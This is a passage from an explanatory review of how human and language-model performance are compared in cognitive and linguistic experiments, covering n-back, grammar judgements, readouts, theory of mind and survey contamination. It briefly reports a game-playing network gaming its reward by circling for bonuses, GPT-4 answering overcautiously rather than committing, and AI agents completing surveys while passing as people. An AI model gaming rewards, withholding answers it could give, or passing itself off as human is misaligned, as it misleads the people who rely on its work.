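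The tasks still differed in some ways. The people read Italian and the models read English, and people could respond at any point up to the end of the sentence, while a model had to choose at the verb. These differences make the exact size of Chinchilla's lead unreliable. They matter much less for the original claim that such models cannot process the sentences, because Chinchilla got most of them right after two examples.

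In a side experiment, Lampinen told Chinchilla that it was about to take part in a language comprehension study and should complete the sentences carefully and grammatically. A person would know what to do, but these instructions hardly changed the model's results. Introducing the sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky helped much more, though Chinchilla still did worse than chance in the hardest condition. Unlike most models now, Chinchilla had not been trained to follow instructions, so today's models would probably respond better to the plain request.

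*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that the design of modern models may give them an advantage over people with nested structures. The models can draw directly on any earlier word, while a human reader has to remember a subject until its verb arrives.

### A memory limit or a misunderstood task?

In the n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter n places earlier. If the letters are K, T, K, the last one is a match in the 2-back version but not the 1-back. Larger values of n are harder because people have to keep more letters in mind and constantly update them. In 2024 Gong and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and concluded that its working memory could hold about three items, much like a person's.

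Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected a different cause. For each version of the task, they gave each model 50 sequences of 24 letters, with a complete worked example before each sequence. The model had to name the letter it was using for comparison before saying whether the two letters matched, so its mistakes showed which task it was doing. The table gives the percentage of times each model named the right letter, for four of the eight models they tested.

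| | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

When asked for the letter two places back, Qwen named the letter one place back almost every time, from the beginning of the sequence to the end. We would assume that a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions. Hu and Lewis also gave Qwen up to ten short practice sequences and corrected its mistakes, but it never got two in a row right.

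Gemma usually began with the right task and drifted into 1-back about halfway through. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced some of its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more they replaced, the more 1-back answers it gave afterward. Its mistakes seem to have acted as examples of a different task. Hu and Lewis report that GPT-3.5 also drifted.

Misunderstanding explains Qwen's results better than Gemma's, since Gemma started correctly and so must have understood the task in some sense. Losing track of an instruction might count as a memory failure, but a different one from being unable to hold enough letters. Hu and Lewis claim only that failing to understand the task or keep following it at least partly explains the low scores. Llama, which clearly understood the task, also got worse as n increased, naming the right letter 57% of the time at 10-back.

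The usual scoring would have hidden much of this. In each sequence, 8 of the 24 letters are matches, so a participant who always says "different" gets 67% right. Llama scored 72% at 10-back, which looks barely better than that strategy, even though it found the exact letter more than half the time.

Hu and Lewis also found that copying the human procedure can make a test less fair. People usually practise on short sequences and receive feedback until they understand the task. When Llama received this kind of practice instead of a complete worked example, its accuracy at 3-back dropped from 93% to 62%.

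### When the instructions describe the wrong task

In 2022 Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick reported that models did about equally well with sensible, irrelevant and misleading instructions. They took this as evidence that models don't use instructions as people do. But they had not tested any people, so their study could not show whether people follow a researcher's instructions or the researcher's apparent purpose when the two conflict.

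*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) compared people's and language models' responses to the same prompts. The underlying task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a passage. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. A misleading instruction asks whether the passage and sentence have many words in common. They do, but the sentence doesn't follow from the passage, so a person or model that answers no is probably doing the underlying task instead.

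The researchers collected 597 responses online and excluded 93 people who had rushed. Each participant's first item was the test, so no earlier item could influence the answer. People usually followed the misleading instructions. T0++ and Flan-T5, two models from 2022, often judged whether the sentence followed from the passage whatever the instruction asked, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but inconsistently. When the instruction asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, all of GPT-4's answers fitted the task of judging whether the sentence followed from the passage, and none of the people's did.

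One prompt with irrelevant instructions inserted a complaint about grammatical inflections between the passage and the sentence, and gave no hint of what to do. People still judged whether the sentence followed from the passage, and were right 79% of the time, compared with 67–83% for the four models. People therefore showed a behavior that Webson and Pavlick had treated as peculiar to models.

In a small pilot study, Webson and colleagues gave students 32 items and told some of them after each answer whether it was correct. Answers were always judged by the underlying task, whatever the instructions said. One student, whose instructions asked whether the sentence paraphrased the passage, soon worked out what was being marked correct and began doing that instead. A student whose instructions asked about grammar became confused and scored poorly, while another with the same instructions eventually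 found the underlying task. Feedback therefore changed the task that people thought they were doing, even though the written question stayed the same.

### Idealised people and endlessly adapted machines

Researchers who don't test people may compare models with an idealized version of human performance. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of defining a mental ability by how humans do it and then exaggerating how well they do it. He gives examples from research on apes, in which human children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger through a plastic screen. Researchers who assume that human ability doesn't depend on such support are likely to overlook the difference in conditions.

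Buckner finds the same bias in complaints about AI. One network learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, and critics said it didn't really understand the task. People have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues in *Fallout 4* to earn points, but nobody concludes that they don't understand the game.

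Millière and Rathkopf describe two related biases in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. The first is to assume that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence, when the cause may be something incidental to the ability. For example, a model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out its reasoning. The second is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. They agree that a memorised list of sums isn't competence at addition, since it doesn't help with a sum that isn't on the list, but they count a general method for adding any two numbers as competence, even if it looks strange to us.

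One objection to these arguments is that they let researchers blame any failure on the test and keep changing it until the model passes. Lampinen acknowledges a long-standing criticism that claims about competence are impossible to disprove. The problem is worse with language models because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. Buckner warns that critics can define "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence so narrowly that no machine qualifies. A model's defenders could make the opposite mistake by defining an ability so loosely that any machine has it.

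The evidence suggests that adaptation doesn't enable every model to succeed. The image networks continued to fail at "same or different", and Qwen failed at 2-back despite instructions, a worked example and corrections. Lampinen describes work by Misra and colleagues on whether models apply a property of a category to its members, such as a fact about birds to robins. Examples helped, but how much depended on the model and on whether a simpler cue pointed to the wrong answer.

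Researchers can also look for an ability inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned to add the way hours add on a clock. The network had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its performance. This is direct evidence of a competence the test scores didn't show. Such evidence is much harder to obtain for a large commercial model.

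### When is an adaptation legitimate?

Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability that the test is meant to measure. This suggests that an adaptation is legitimate if it helps participants take in the material, understand the task or express an answer, without supplying any of that ability. A participant who understood the task perfectly but lacked the ability should still fail. To apply this rule honestly, researchers need to define the ability before they see the results and report every adaptation they tried.

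Lampinen's two example sentences pass this test. A system that ignores grammar and matches each inner verb to the nearest noun would get "the children build" and "the professor buys" right, so the examples would not correct it. It would still fail in the hardest condition, where the nearest noun is plural and the verb should be singular. In both examples, though, the inner verb differs in number from the first noun. A system that learned to choose the opposite number from the first noun would succeed in the hardest condition. It would fail whenever the first two nouns were both singular or both plural, but Chinchilla got less than 8% of those sentences wrong. Lampinen also tried several sets of examples and reported the less successful ones.

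In the n-back task, a worked example is legitimate because it explains the task without revealing any answers in the new sequence. Hu and Lewis also tried a reply format in which the model listed the most recent letters at every step, and even the weak models improved greatly. If the test is meant to measure memory, this format breaks the rule, because the model only has to copy the letter two places back from its previous reply, which listed it as one place back. Hu and Lewis acknowledge that this changes the task and that people wouldn't have time to recite the letters.

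Feedback is legitimate in the nested-sentence experiment, where everyone is supposed to be judging grammar, but not in the experiment on misleading instructions. That experiment tests whether participants follow the instructions as written, and feedback teaches them to do something else.

Whether the changes in Firestone's examples are fair depends on the claim being tested. Adding a retina to a network is fair if the claim concerns what happens after light reaches the eye, but it would defeat the purpose of a test of visual detail. Giving people a short list of labels makes their answers comparable with the network's, but the words "crossword puzzle" also tell them what to look for, so the result can't show that they would have seen a crossword unprompted. Choosing separate patches for people and networks is a fair way to test whether both show a sudden drop in accuracy, but not whether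 they recognise objects by the same features, because the patches were chosen to differ.

Whether people and models should both get the practice items in Kamath and colleagues' study, or neither should, depends on the aim. If the aim is to compare judgements of likelihood, models should get the practice too, since it mainly explains how to use the scale. To learn how models judge likelihood without coaching, it is better to test people without practice as well.

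The rule cannot settle a dispute about what an ability includes. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which those models did badly without a programming tool. People have to count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf regard counting as separate from reasoning by analogy, which would make it fair to let the models use the tool. Someone who thinks that applying a familiar relation in an unfamiliar order is central to analogy could reasonably object that the tool does part of the reasoning. Researchers could test the counting on its own, then see whether models that can count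 in the new alphabet still fail the puzzles.

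## How should an AI system's answer be read?

When a person presses a key or moves a slider, the researcher has one answer to record. With a model, the researcher can record the words it produces or the probabilities behind them. Each way of taking an answer from a model is called a readout. Two readouts of the same model can support opposite conclusions, and a dispute about whether models know English grammar depended largely on which readout the researchers chose.

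### Four readouts of one sentence pair

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates several ways to test whether a model distinguishes the grammatical sentence "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". The probabilities below are invented.

The most familiar way to read a model's answer is to use its written reply. The researcher shows the model a sentence, asks whether it is a good English sentence, and records a yes or no. Repeating the question several times gives a proportion, such as "yes" in eight runs out of ten.

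A second way to read the answer is to use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the software picks a word. Suppose they are as follows, with the remaining probability going to other words.

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Every child have studied | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At temperature 0 the model would answer "yes" both times, which would hide a difference in its probabilities. "Yes" is about five times as likely as "no" for the first sentence but only twice as likely for the second. Hu and Levy count a judgement as right only if the right word is more likely than the wrong one, so this model would get the second sentence wrong. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compares the two ratios, so the model would get the pair right.

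The researcher can also use a forced choice, showing both sentences together and asking which is better. It is best to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, since a model may favour whichever sentence comes first.

The third readout is the probability the model gives a sentence, which the researcher can measure without asking a question. It is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's words, each given the words before it. Suppose "Every" has a probability of 0.001 at the start of a text and "child" has 0.01 after "Every". If the probability of "has" is then 0.05 and that of "studied" is 0.002, the probability of "Every child has studied" is one in a billion. If the probability of "have" is only 0.0005 and that of "studied" is then 0.004, the probability of "Every child have studied" is one in 50 billion. Almost any sentence has a tiny probability, but the grammatical version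 is 50 times likelier.

For the fourth readout, the researcher asks the model to state a distribution in words, such as by estimating how many of 100 native speakers would accept the sentence. Wu and colleagues use stated distributions in CogGym. One run can yield a whole distribution, so the researcher needs far fewer runs. However, the model generates the estimate like any other text, and it may not match how often the model itself would answer "yes".

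Researchers can get written replies and stated distributions from any model. Sentence probabilities are harder to get, because they require the probabilities of words that the model didn't choose. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to these probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper, and offered no probabilities for its chat models. If a company reveals probabilities only for the words its model generates, researchers may still be able to compare "yes" with "no", but they can't score a sentence of their own.

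When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of each answer depends on that reasoning. Once the model has written that "child" is singular and needs "has", the probability of "no" for the second sentence will be close to 1, but another run might produce reasoning that leads to "yes". To estimate the overall chance of a "yes", researchers have to average over many pieces of reasoning, in practice by running the prompt repeatedly and counting the replies. They can still calculate sentence probabilities for an open reasoning model, but these leave out the reasoning it would normally use to reach a judgement.

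### Asking a model and measuring it

Hu and Levy tested whether asking a model about language gives the same results as measuring its probabilities. They used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), to judge single sentences, and to choose the better of two sentences. For each task, they measured the relevant probabilities directly and also asked the model the question in three ways.

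Measuring a model directly nearly always worked as well as asking it, or better. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a grammatical rule even if it answers questions about that rule incorrectly. A model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could learn a lot of grammar and still be unable to answer a question about it.

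The comparison for single sentences slightly favored direct measurement, which only had to rank the grammatical sentence above its partner, while the yes-or-no answers had to be right about each sentence separately. A model biased toward "yes" would fail the yes-or-no test even if it could rank every pair correctly. The forced choice removes this difference because both methods then compare the same two sentences. All the models that did better than chance improved when they were given both sentences, but direct measurement was generally still more accurate.

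In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank tested whether the extra work of answering a question is harder for weaker models. They used 13 open models without post-training, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths). For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the models questions with measuring the probabilities they assigned to words. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the models write out an answer with having them choose one from a list.

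The easier method usually gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for word prediction and number patterns, narrowly so for grammar, and not significant for the trick questions. One family of models, Pythia, mostly didn't show the trend. When Hu and Frank tested one model on word prediction and number patterns at ten points during its training, its ability showed up earlier with the easier method. A researcher who only asks questions could therefore conclude that an ability appears suddenly in large models when smaller ones already have some of it.

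The trick questions show that an easier readout can also make a model look more capable than it is. Some of them are variants of the bat-and-ball puzzle that GPT-3 got wrong. Small models gave slightly more probability to right answers than to tempting ones, so they did reasonably well when those were the only options. But they gave much more probability to answers that were neither, so it would be an overstatement to say that they could solve the problems.

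### The grammar dispute

The best-known argument about readouts began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They wrote or collected 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight points of grammar. They asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each model judged every sentence ten times, giving 2,400 answers in total.

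Eighty native English speakers judged the same sentences. Each person saw the ten sentences for one point of grammar, repeated ten times in random order, along with attention checks. The researchers removed another 14 people who failed those checks.

People did well on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models were right only 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". Because half the sentences were grammatical, these figures determine how often the models were right about each kind.

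| | Right overall | Answered "yes" | Right on grammatical sentences | Right on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59% | 60% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 56% | 89% | about 95% | about 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

The models' answers to the same sentence also varied. In a typical set of ten, nearly two differed from the majority. Dentella and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had no consistent rule, but they had left the models on their default settings, where chance affects the choice of words. People who see a sentence ten times in about nine minutes can also remember what they said before. The low accuracy is harder to explain in these ways. When the researchers kept only each model's most frequent answer to a sentence, the bias towards "yes" became stronger, at 85%.

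Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied by scoring the sentences differently. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the point of grammar, then compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to the two. Both models were perfect or nearly perfect on seven of the eight points. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, where people had also scored below chance, at 47.1%.

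They also compared the models with people sentence by sentence. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because any model that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones will correlate with people who do the same, even if its probabilities don't reflect which violations people find worse.

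Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. About 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical. Others consistently accepted "themselves" for a single person. These people may speak a slightly different English, in which case the key scores correct judgments about their own English as errors.

Finally, Hu and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the instructions that people had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it wasn't. The bias towards "yes" remained for davinci2 but disappeared for davinci3, so davinci3's bias depended on how it had to answer. Even without the bias, davinci3's accuracy stayed near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people.

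### Were people and models held to the same standard?

In *Reply to Hu et al*, the original team (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that Hu and colleagues had applied different standards to people and models. People had judged single sentences, whereas the models only had to rank two versions of a sentence. Nobody had measured people's probabilities, so the comparison was between people's judgements and the models' probabilities.

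To put the models in the same position as people, Leivada and colleagues looked for a cut-off that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by probability alone. The best possible cut-off classified 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. The models had scored almost the same by answering questions.

The same researchers also disputed how Hu and colleagues had scored the repeated experiment. One model's reply was a sentence about meeting two people, followed by a stray C, and Hu and colleagues had counted it as the answer C. When the researchers marked such replies wrong, people did better than both older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still did better than the older models, though the test sentences were online by then. Hu and colleagues could not check the newer models' sentence probabilities, so their best evidence about those models came from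 the method they had criticised.

The most developed answer to the cut-off objection came a year later, from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They argue that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. If *m* is the message and ε is the small chance of a grammatical slip, then roughly:

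- log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(*m*)
- log P(ungrammatical partner) = log P(*m*) + log ε + a constant

Subtracting the log probability of one sentence from that of the other isolates the effect of the error only if both sentences express nearly the same message. Suppose one message has a probability of one in a million, another has one in a billion, and an error makes a sentence 100 times less likely. The common message with the error then has a probability of one in 100 million, ten times that of the rare message without it. No single probability cut-off could therefore separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, even if the model captured the grammar perfectly.

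Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Models ranked around 80% of the English pairs correctly. When all the sentences were mixed together, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairs with a larger gap in probability also tended to have a larger gap in human ratings. This last result is better evidence of similarity than the earlier correlations, because it depends on how bad people find each error.

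The theory explains why a cut-off fails, but it doesn't show that models judge sentences as people do. Speakers can reject "Every child have studied" on its own, and a raw sentence probability doesn't provide that judgement. Leivada and colleagues are right that the evidence from pairs cannot establish human-like judgement of single sentences, though it does establish that the models had learned many of the distinctions their answers didn't reveal. Researchers could make the comparison more even by giving people and models the same forced choice. Measuring people's expectations directly is harder, but Hu and Frank suggest that the time someone takes to react to a word might be a rough counterpart to a model's probability for it.

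### Comprehension instead of grammar

Dentella, Günther and other colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids questions about grammar (*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, 2024). Seven models and 400 people read short texts and answered questions about them, giving 26,680 answers in all. One text said that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Some participants had to reply in one word, and others could write as much as they liked.

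The models averaged no better than chance, though GPT-4 was right 83% of the time. People were more accurate and rarely changed their answers. Models were more accurate and more consistent when they had to answer in one word, but reply length made no clear difference for people. Hu and Levy's main objection doesn't apply here, because a question about who deceived whom requires no knowledge of what "grammatical" means. The result still depends on the answer format, and the average is a poor guide to how the best model performs.

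### When "it is unclear" counts as wrong

A model's written reply can also omit an answer that the model would choose if pressed. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. The researchers gave five kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2, in 15 separate conversations per model, and to 250 people. Follow-up experiments brought the number of people to 1,907.

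GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except one about social blunders. In one story from that test, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but it often replied that the story didn't say whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 replies said that the speaker in a story did know.

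Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to work out what Lisa knew, it might think of several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might have a preferred answer but be reluctant to commit to it. To distinguish between these, they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, which fits the third explanation much better than the others. Its original answer was also strictly true, since the story doesn't specify what Lisa knew. People seem to have understood that the researchers wanted the likeliest explanation.

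The reworded question would not be enough on its own, because a model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would also pass. This is apparently how LLaMA2 outscored people on the original test, where the expected answer was always "no". When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to have known, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory. GPT-4's results still suggested excessive caution. They don't show its cause, though the researchers suspected the measures developers use to stop models from making unsupported claims.

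### Newer models

Most of the models in these disputes date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores don't show how current models would perform. Asking a model directly has since become a much better method. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models and found that asking the models and measuring the probabilities they assign to text both gave accurate results.

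Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers about grammar reflect the probabilities it uses to produce sentences. If they do, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The study found no sign of this. A model may therefore answer a grammar question correctly without drawing on those probabilities, much as a person can recite a rule and still break it in conversation.

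In an experiment published in October 2026, Pasternak found that asking can now do better than measuring. He tested whether 17 open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families understand emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural answer, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

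Sentence probability was better than chance for all 17 models and was the best method for the small ones. For several larger models, the forced choice was clearly better. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with one wording of the question and 91.7% with another, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time generally gave worse results than the forced choice. Pasternak didn't test people, so these scores measure agreement with linguists' expectations.

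He suspected that sentence probability did worse because models seldom emphasise words without being asked, so both sentences in a pair are improbable and comparing them is less reliable. In a forced choice, the model only has to read the emphasis. To test this, he replaced the usual styles with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but further for sentence probability. The number of comparisons in which the forced choice was significantly better rose from five to twelve.

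Hu and Levy suggested treating sentence probability as a model's competence and its replies as performance. That is hard to defend when the replies are more accurate than the probabilities. Pasternak proposes that the two measures may test different abilities, with probabilities closer to producing language and questions closer to understanding it. He also took the models' choices from the first word of the answer, so they could not reason first. Replies written after reasoning could be more accurate still.

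## Which people and which AI systems should be sampled?

Kamath and colleagues' participants were native English speakers who had signed up to answer questions online for money. Many researchers recruit this way because it is quick, and then describe the results as "human". A model that matches these participants may still answer quite differently from most of the world's population.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people in 65 nations who had taken the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults about subjects such as religion, trust and politics. The researchers asked the model the same questions, 1,000 times each, and calculated how closely its answers matched the average answers in each nation. The match weakened as cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70 across the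 49 nations that had a distance score. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. Its answers were still not typical of Americans, and on two of the main dimensions along which answers varied, the model was an outlier among all the nations.

Another of their tasks tests how people group things. Given shampoo, hair and beard, someone may pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, or shampoo with hair because people use shampoo on hair. People in rich Western countries pair by kind more often than people elsewhere. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. A study with Dutch participants would therefore have found that the model groups things as humans do, while a study in a country where people usually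 pair shampoo with hair would have found that it doesn't.

The choice of population matters for newer models too. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) asked 160 English speakers and 160 Chinese speakers about scenes such as a table with a plate of fruit at each end and one in the middle. The participant plays Ava, at one end, and Irie stands at the other. One of them says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", and the participant says which fruit is left. The table below gives the percentage of answers in which the fruit near Irie was gone and the fruit near Ava was left.

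| | Ava says "that plate" | Irie says "this plate" |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 82 | 63 |
| Chinese speakers | 53 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English | 58 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Chinese | 62 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in English | 38 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese | 20 | 0 |

English speakers were surer that "that" meant the far plate, while Chinese speakers more readily took Irie's point of view. A model that matched one group perfectly would be more than 20 points away from the other on both questions. (Some of this difference could come from recruitment, since the English speakers came from Prolific and the Chinese speakers from another platform, Credamo.)

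Wang and colleagues conclude that the five models they tested showed no such difference between languages. This fits Gemini, but Claude's answers differed greatly between the two. In Chinese, Claude never took Irie's point of view when she said "this", the reverse of what Chinese speakers did. All five models also often answered that all three plates were left, which almost nobody did in either language.

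### Experts, children and careful participants

Which people to sample depends on the claim. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to consider whether they need novices, experts or both, and to leave out members of their own team. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, students average 50%, and working chemists average 85%. Whether the model "beats humans" depends on which group the researcher tested. Cowley and colleagues also found published claims with weaker support, including one that an image classifier had exceeded human performance, which was based on testing a single person.

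*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. If a report calls the participants experts, it should name their field. Developers should also report any important differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human results, they should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical.

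Comparisons with children need particular care, because saying that a model performs at a certain age level suggests that it has the other abilities of a child that age. Lin cites a 2024 report that GPT-4 solved problems about false beliefs at the level of a six-year-old. A six-year-old who solves such problems can usually do many related things, but a model with the same score may not be able to. In another study that Lin cites, GPT-4's accuracy on one variant of these problems fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. Researchers would have to give children both versions to find out whether children's accuracy also falls.

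Pay may also change the comparison. People who earn more for right answers may check their work, which could raise human scores on a long logic problem but would probably make little difference to a quick judgement about a word. Researchers therefore have a good reason to reward accuracy if they want to know what people are able to do, but not if they are studying everyday carelessness. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to check that the pay is fair and the task is not too tiring.

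The choice of recruitment platform can affect data quality more than researchers expect. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compares 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Platforms with their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces that draw on many suppliers. They charged more, but they were the cheapest source of data that met a quality threshold. This doesn't show that higher pay improves answers, because what a platform charges is not what participants earn. Prolific, which has its own panel, funded the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

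### Participants who ask a chatbot

A participant can now paste a question into a chatbot and submit its reply. Some of the "human" data then come from the kind of system the researcher wants to compare with people.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tried to measure how often survey participants use AI to answer. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

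The flagged participants wrote differently. These are the results for a question about how drone operators should handle people's data:

| | Flagged | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 31 words | 12 words |
| Median number of themes | 4 | 1 |
| Average similarity in meaning within the group | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Asked for their data to be deleted | 11% | 30% |

Each flagged answer covered more than the unflagged ones did, but the flagged answers were also more similar to one another. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. The unflagged participants most often chose someone they knew, such as a relative who had died.

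Xu and Malkin could not confirm which participants had used AI. In addition, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so some of the differences in the table may be due to the platform rather than AI use. Flagged participants did worse on a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood the survey (67% right, compared with 91%), although all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Perhaps these participants used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest.

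Other estimates for Prolific are similar. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 participants submitted text they had probably not typed themselves. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that saw obvious signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, so researchers can't assume that 9% applies to every study.

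People who get help from a chatbot are a different problem from software that completes a whole survey by itself, and *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that warnings about AI in surveys confuse the two. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete a survey without failing the usual checks, which is weaker evidence than finding such agents among real participants. The ten-platform study looked for them and flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged respondents resembled older scripts more than chatbots. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check these figures because Prolific has not released its detection tool. Prolific employs two of the study's authors and one of the reply's.

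Undetected chatbot use by participants can bias a comparison. Suppose people's ratings of an item average 40, with a standard deviation of 20, and a chatbot always answers 80. If one participant in ten submits the chatbot's answer, the "human" average rises to 44, and the gap between people and the chatbot shrinks from 40 points to 36. The standard deviation rises to about 22 because of the small cluster at 80, so people also look more varied than they are. If the chatbot didn't change its answer when the experimenter changed the prompt, the measured effect of that change on people would also shrink by a tenth. A second human group wouldn't reveal these biases if its members used AI just as often.

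On tests with right answers, the main danger is an inflated human score. In the keystroke study, Prolific participants who seemed to have outside help scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Simulations in the same paper suggest that this much undetected help could reduce measured effects by 10% and require up to 30% more participants.

It is hard to stop participants from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked a further 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they flagged nobody, but the drop of four cases could easily be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates tasks with a lot of writing as the most vulnerable and supervised sessions as safer. A slider like the one Kamath and colleagues used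 gives participants less reason to use AI, but they still could.

### A hundred runs of one model

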